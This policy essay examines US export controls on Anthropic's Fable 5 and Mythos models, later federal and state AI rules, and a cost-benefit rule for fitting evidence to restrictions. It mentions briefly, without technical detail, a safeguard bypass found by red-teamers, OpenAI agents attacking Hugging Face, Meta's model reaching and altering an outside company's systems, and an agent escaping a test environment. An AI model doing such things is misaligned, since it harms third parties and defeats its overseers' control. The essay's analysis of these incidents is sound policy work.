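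The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter privately. Before it was published, Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* judged that the legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act. According to Harvard Law Review, the published letter cited that Act and a rule on exports that a foreign military intelligence service might use. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no reason why the restrictions were necessary, but threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed.

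In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But it finds no precedent for using those grounds to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country.

### What Anthropic did to get the models back

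Lutnick wrote in his letter of 26 June that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that he didn't elaborate.

Anthropic's own account is more specific. It trained a new safety classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also promised to:

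- give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, so that officials can test both the models and their safeguards before a broad release;
- investigate significant bypasses quickly and tell officials about them;
- provide staff and computing for joint research;
- work towards a shared, voluntary testing standard for the whole industry.

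Anthropic presents these as commitments and doesn't say which of them Commerce required. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the extra safeguards as part of an agreement with the government.

The agreement also had drawbacks for users. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, and some users complained that Fable 5 now refused basic questions about biology.

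### The evidence on each side

Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued the same day, that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability, and that nobody had shown the company a worrying bypass that had led to a harmful result. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new releases.

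Anthropic repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and it did not ask the government to wait for harm.

After two weeks of testing, Anthropic had a stronger version of its marginal-risk argument. It reported that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, which every model Anthropic tried could reproduce, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

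According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials described a more serious problem, in which Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he had refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, citing a Politico report, says officials felt they had "proof" that Amazon's findings were serious enough, and quotes one official who called the controls "a last resort".

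Nolan reports that an official also told Axios the order covered only Anthropic because other models on the market had not exceeded the capability level that Mythos had reached. The official said any future model that did so would have to go through the government before release. This partly answers Anthropic's comparison of what the bypass had produced with what other models could produce, because the official was comparing everything the models could do. A shallow bypass matters more when the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous, because someone might find a deeper one.

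A shallow bypass is weak evidence that a deeper one exists. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has narrow flaws. As an invented example, suppose officials thought there was a 10% chance that Fable 5's safeguards were seriously broken, and that testers find a narrow bypass in every broken system and in 90% of sound ones. Finding one should then raise the officials' estimate only to 11%. A bypass that gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, however, would itself be a serious failure.

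Whether the evidence justified the order therefore depends heavily on which account of Amazon's finding is right. The public record fits Anthropic's better. Hoefer (2026) reports in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. The government also lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked one technique, which would be a surprisingly small fix if the full abilities had been open to anyone. However, most of this record comes from Anthropic, which had much to gain from being believed.

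Amazon's finding was a piece of expert red-teaming with no comparison group. Anthropic supplied the comparison, but only after the order.

Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that worries about Chinese access to Mythos had also contributed to the decision. If the White House had proof that a foreign group was using the model, that would be much better evidence of danger than a laboratory demonstration. But Semafor could not establish which organisation had gained access, or how the White House had learned of it. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter.

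### A decision that outsiders could not check

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the missing evidence within a week. They asked what "evidentiary thresholds" he had applied, about the technical evaluations behind the order, and what Anthropic would have to do to get it lifted. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard.

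Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, gave the fullest official answer on the record at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was not based on a phone call but "on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department.

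That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's work. According to the company, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the order, though they may have reached that view only after the order. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's launch.

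Acting quickly on weak evidence can be reasonable. Losing a model for a few weeks does less harm than a wave of serious break-ins, and officials can reverse a pause. They might reasonably have asked for a week to repeat Amazon's test on Fable 5 and its rivals. Instead they imposed the order "until further notice", without publishing a reason or stating the conditions for lifting it.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out that the order was retaliation against Anthropic. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes. Sacks denied any connection, but Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Just Security pointed out that the Commerce Department could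 end the speculation by publishing guidance on the threat and on what would resolve it.

In June the government acted about a day after a phone call, on evidence that hardly anyone outside the government could examine. Critics of the demonstrated-harm standard mostly fear the opposite, a government that waits too long. Advocates of waiting for demonstrated harm can fairly cite the June action as a reason to make officials show their evidence. Anthropic, which favours compulsory testing, was asking for much the same thing, and neither argument requires that someone be hurt before the government acts.

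### The June executive order

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that seemed to set out a gentler approach. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

A model's demonstrated capability, rather than a catastrophe, prompted this policy. In April, Anthropic strictly limited the release of Mythos and warned that the model was good at finding software vulnerabilities. The Straits Times reports that the administration's work on safety accelerated after that warning.

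The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

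This is close to an if-then commitment, but the threshold is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether officials have set it sensibly or applied it equally. The benchmark also covers only cyber capability, so a model that was unusually helpful with biology but mediocre at hacking would apparently fall outside the order.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Ten days later, Commerce required Anthropic to get a licence, though it used a different legal power and so didn't strictly contradict the order. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. For the 18 days the controls lasted, Anthropic was in effect subject to the rule-out standard.

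The threat of export controls remains. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had already limited the first release of its next models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The request followed a preview of what the models could do, and no reported flaw seems to have prompted it.

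### Why the August framework left out open-weight models

The administration finalised the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. At a briefing on 4 August, it told staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI that open-weight models would not go through the safety tests, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through safety tests*.

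The framework defines a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) cites a person familiar with the briefing who said nobody had defined state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly says nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

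No official is reported to have said that open models were exempted because there was too little evidence of danger. The White House did not comment on the exclusion, according to Tech Brew. Around the same time, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross made arguments about competition and the speed of change. He said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that he wanted the world to prefer American versions, and he warned that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

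Outsiders have suggested other reasons for the exemption. Tech Brew points out that users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so reviewing them is fairly pointless. Hoefer, of the firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". A source familiar with the discussions added that the framework relies on companies wanting the government's favor, which China doesn't care about. Mark MacCarthy, writing in Tech Policy Press, thinks the exemption resulted partly from a successful campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology firms.

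The point about safeguards is sound, but the framework was also meant to measure capability, and a retrained copy of an open model can be tested for that. Officials can also test an open model without its developer's cooperation once the weights are public, as CAISI and its British counterpart did with Kimi K3, but by then nobody can withdraw the model. The exemption therefore gives up early testing for the models where it would be most useful.

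MacCarthy's American example is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached and altered an outside company's systems during cybersecurity testing. Meta planned to publish the next version's weights, which would have put that version outside the framework.

The exemption may not be permanent, since officials told companies at the August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*). On 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still unpublished. A coalition from the left and the right had asked for its release, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Open-source developers mostly did not get the preview that the large companies received.

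### The accord and the bills

By autumn the administration had several serious incidents to consider, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, but it still chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks: internal controls, an internal team to verify them, outside auditors, and a board committee that reads the auditors' reports. The accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

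Meta and Nvidia, which both publish open-weight models, signed the accord, so it might cover some models that the August framework leaves out. It doesn't cover Moonshot or Alibaba, which did not sign.

On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. The audits could produce much of the evidence that both sides of the debate say they want, but the public will benefit only if someone publishes the results.

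Other parts of the government are relying on existing laws. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel testimony and documents. A new interagency group, the Super Intelligence Force, is considering whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies to account. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the group must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, or by about the start of February. Liability fits the demonstrated-harm standard best of all these measures, because it mostly applies after someone has been harmed.

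The administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. In August, five Democratic senators asked Trump to work with Congress on a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American models. They argued that "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems make Chinese alternatives look more predictable. Bessent has proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a significant say, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers.

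The Remote Access Security Act, which was pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the June order, would let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled technology. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have the power it used against Anthropic in that order. The bill would settle whether Commerce has that power over closed models, but it does not specify how much evidence Commerce would need to use it. If the bill is still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

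## Fitting the evidence required to the restriction proposed

The first premise in the case for waiting is that restrictions are burdensome, which is true mainly of bans on publishing weights. A duty to publish test results is far less of a burden, so it makes little sense to demand the same proof for both. The main middle position is that restrictions should require more evidence when they are more burdensome or harder to undo.

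### A rule for when to act

Let p be the probability that the models in question cause a catastrophe in a given year if the government does nothing, and L the loss if they do. A restriction costs C a year and removes a share e of the risk. It prevents an expected loss of p × e × L, so it is worth having when that exceeds C:

$$p\,e\,L > C \quad\Rightarrow\quad p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Here is the rule with invented figures and a loss of $1 trillion:

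| Restriction | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Worth having if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | $10 million | 5% | 0.02% |
| Release ban | $10 billion | 50% | 2% |
| Release ban, most attackers switch to foreign models | $10 billion | 5% | 20% |
| Release ban, nearly all attackers switch | $10 billion | 1% | 100% |

An official choosing between the disclosure duty and the ban should count only what the ban adds. The ban costs another $9.99 billion and removes another 45% of the risk, which raises its threshold to about 2.2%. Anyone whose estimate falls between 0.02% and 2.2% should support the disclosure duty and oppose the ban.

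Many serious estimates fall within that range. The forecasters who predicted the Cambridge laboratory trial put the chance of a human-caused outbreak on roughly this scale in 2028 at 0.2%. If AI models accounted for half of that, p would be 0.1%, and the disclosure duty would need no further evidence. To justify the ban, the official would need evidence about 20 times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it isn't.

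The least supported number in the example is the 5% for disclosure. A developer that has to publish its tests may test more carefully, and outsiders may notice a careless assessment, but nobody seems to have measured how much risk this removes. If the true figure were 0.5%, the threshold would be 0.2%, still far below the ban's.

### If attackers can switch

The last two rows of the table show why evidence of danger isn't enough to justify a ban. If nine out of ten attackers whom the ban would have stopped switch to an equally capable foreign model, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%. If 49 out of 50 switch, the ban breaks even only if a catastrophe is certain.

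Attackers are probably more willing than honest users to switch to another model. A hospital may refuse to run a Chinese model, but an extortion gang has no reason to refuse. A ban could therefore prevent much less misuse than intended while still placing most of the expected burden on honest users.

Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to Hugging Face figures cited by the Manhattan Institute. An American ban would hinder attackers most if it covered an American model well ahead of every foreign open model, because they would have to use a weaker one until foreign developers caught up.

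Some measures work whichever AI model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses none. In their 2025 paper in Science, Bommasani and colleagues recommend stronger downstream defences, such as more secure software and attention to the companies that sell biological materials.

### What a test is worth

The rule so far counts only the harm that a restriction prevents directly. But a testing requirement can be very useful even if it prevents no harm by itself, because the test results may change what officials do next.

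Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an official thinks a new model has a 1% chance of causing catastrophe, which is too low to justify the ban. A test has a 10% chance of an alarming result, which would raise the estimate to 8%. Otherwise the estimate falls to about 0.2%. After an alarming result, the ban would prevent an expected loss of $40 billion at a cost of $10 billion, a net gain of $30 billion. A 10% chance of that gain makes the test worth up to $3 billion.

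For open weights, this works only if the test comes before release.

Bommasani and colleagues mostly recommend measures of this kind, which require no evidence beyond the fact that experts disagree. They want policymakers to encourage testing before release, require major companies to tell the public more about their safety practices, and monitor harms after release. They also want legal protection for outside researchers. Officials need evidence about misuse, but researchers who gather it by getting round a model's safeguards usually break the developer's terms of service and risk a ban or a lawsuit.

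Testers should also disclose the conditions they worked under, such as whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to publish unfavorable results. Casper and colleagues' process rules have much the same purpose.

### The state laws

California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws at the less burdensome end of the range. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

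California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and now in force, requires developers of frontier models to publish reports on their testing and precautions. According to MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, developers with at least $500 million in revenue must also write detailed safety frameworks. According to the Governor of California (2025), companies report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can enforce civil penalties.

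SB 53 targets catastrophic risks, on the scale of 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage, but a developer's duties depend on the computing power used in training and the size of its business. These duties apply without anyone first having to show that a particular model is dangerous. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls this a "very light-touch approach" in its analysis. The committee notes that the vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

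New York's RAISE Act was also stricter at first. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred releases that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The enacted version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, seems to have dropped that ban and is much closer to California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* groups the two laws with Illinois's SB 315 as signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks.

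No federal statute overrides these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that attempts to override them have so far come from an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, now wants stricter state laws to survive.

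The first premise is weak when applied to laws like these. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* finds that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. The law should therefore add little cost, though it may also add little safety. Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions were traded away.

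The laws could also produce better evidence. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that states require developers to report incidents but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence developers must keep. A report that an agent escaped its test environment is much less useful if the company has deleted the logs.

### Designs with a power to block

In November 2026 California published proposals that combine several levels of restriction. Licensed independent auditors would test large developers' models against state standards, even if no one suspected a problem. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. For imminent catastrophic risks, the deadline would be 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom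 wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

The state could also order an emergency shutdown, but only on "compelling evidence" of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The order would take effect before a judge reviewed it.

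That is a much stricter demand for evidence than the decision rule implies. Suppose a ten-day shutdown costs $1 billion and removes 90% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss. The shutdown would be worth ordering if the probability of that loss were about 0.11%, which is too low to count as compelling evidence. The extra strictness is still reasonable, because the rule depends on officials estimating p honestly. After the 18 days of export controls on Anthropic's models in June, a developer could fairly want protection against an order based on weak evidence or a grudge.

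The proposals aren't law. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom has drafted bills and wants the legislature to pass them within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators can introduce them from 7 December.

In June, Anthropic (2026) set out a similar range in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Companies that meet both a computing threshold and a threshold for revenue or research spending would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and the results of tests for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the others worse. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator.

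Anthropic is less certain about how to block a dangerous model and offers several options. In one, an agency could act only on specific violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator without enough access, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the developer's safeguards. One proposed limit would bar the agency from substituting its own view of the risk, and another would require it to go to court. Officials could act before anyone was hurt, but only with a documented finding.

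The framework suits closed models better than open ones. It doesn't require the evaluator to finish before a release, and its remedies include fines, a ban on deploying further models, and limits on access to a model already in use. None of these remedies would take published weights out of circulation.

Even a compulsory test before release may not solve this. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal design in which CAISI must evaluate a model first but can't block it, and the developer can proceed if CAISI misses its deadline. The test's effect on developers therefore depends on how many staff CAISI has.

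The evaluators' independence also matters. A METR staff member told California senators that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. California's panel suggests that officials assign auditors to companies, and Anthropic suggests random assignment in high-stakes cases.

The Manhattan Institute's proposal requires the most evidence before a release, although it aims to get more open models published. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and against rivals who train on their models' output. Under the proposal, laboratories that claim this protection would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after the models pass independent risk evaluations.

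This is the rule-out standard for those releases. It seems fair, because the developer gets something in return for accepting the burden of proof. But the models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. The institute admits that the range of capability that meets both conditions is narrow. That range could disappear if the best Chinese models became too dangerous to match.

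### Will light duties grow?

Advocates of openness worry that a light duty is the first step towards a heavier one. The blogger thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who accepted that the bill would not kill open source but called it awful because a regulator could later move the thresholds. He replies that no bill can both address catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government later learns.

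California's record partly supports the worry. The state went from a disclosure law to a proposed shutdown power in 14 months, and SB 53 itself calls for recommended updates every year. But the proposals followed the attack on Hugging Face and other serious incidents, and a rule that ties restrictions to evidence ought to tighten when the evidence gets worse. Laws can also become weaker, as when New York's lost its bar on releases and when Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026 with a version based mainly on notices. Advocates could ask for duties that expire unless legislators renew them, which would make it harder for poorly justified duties to stay in force by default.

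Their other worry is that light duties burden small developers most. A duty that costs $10 million to meet would take 2% of revenue from a company that earns $500 million and 0.02% from one that earns $50 billion. Revenue thresholds solve most of this by exempting small companies from the heavier duties, but then a small developer could publish a dangerous model without much scrutiny. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may become cheaper to train and suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capability. That threshold would apply to small developers too, so they would have to pay for at least enough testing to find out whether their models exceed it.

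A ban could hurt small companies much more. According to AI Central's *Cui Bono*, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House in July on behalf of 179 start-ups, arguing that they needed access to foreign open-weight models to stay in business.

### The decision to publish weights

Critics of openness have the opposite complaint, that disclosure can't recall a published model. If a developer releases the weights and the test results on the same day, the public learns what the model can do when it is already too late to withdraw it. A shutdown order has the same weakness. According to *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, California's report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

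The critics are right that somebody still has to decide whether to publish a model's weights, but officials or developers can postpone that irreversible step. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer, has proposed starting with monitored access on its own servers and widening it towards a full release only as evidence supports each stage. Özcan and colleagues would make the conditions for release stricter as models become more capable, and might eventually limit some weights to verified users. Either approach produces evidence while the developer can still change course, but delays people who want to download the model.

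People who disagree about the danger can accept all of this. Whether they put the yearly probability at 0.1% or 1%, they should support disclosure, and they may also support testing before release if the delay is short. Requiring observed harm before any restriction is very hard to defend when some restrictions are so light.

They may still disagree about the release itself, partly because the rule depends heavily on L. At $10 million a life, near the figure American agencies use, a loss of $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths. A pandemic that killed ten million people would be a loss of $100 trillion, which would lower the threshold for the release ban from 2% to 0.02%. No trial or simulation could reliably distinguish a yearly probability of 0.02% from one of 0.002%, so for harms on that scale, the decision to publish may depend on who bears the burden of proof.
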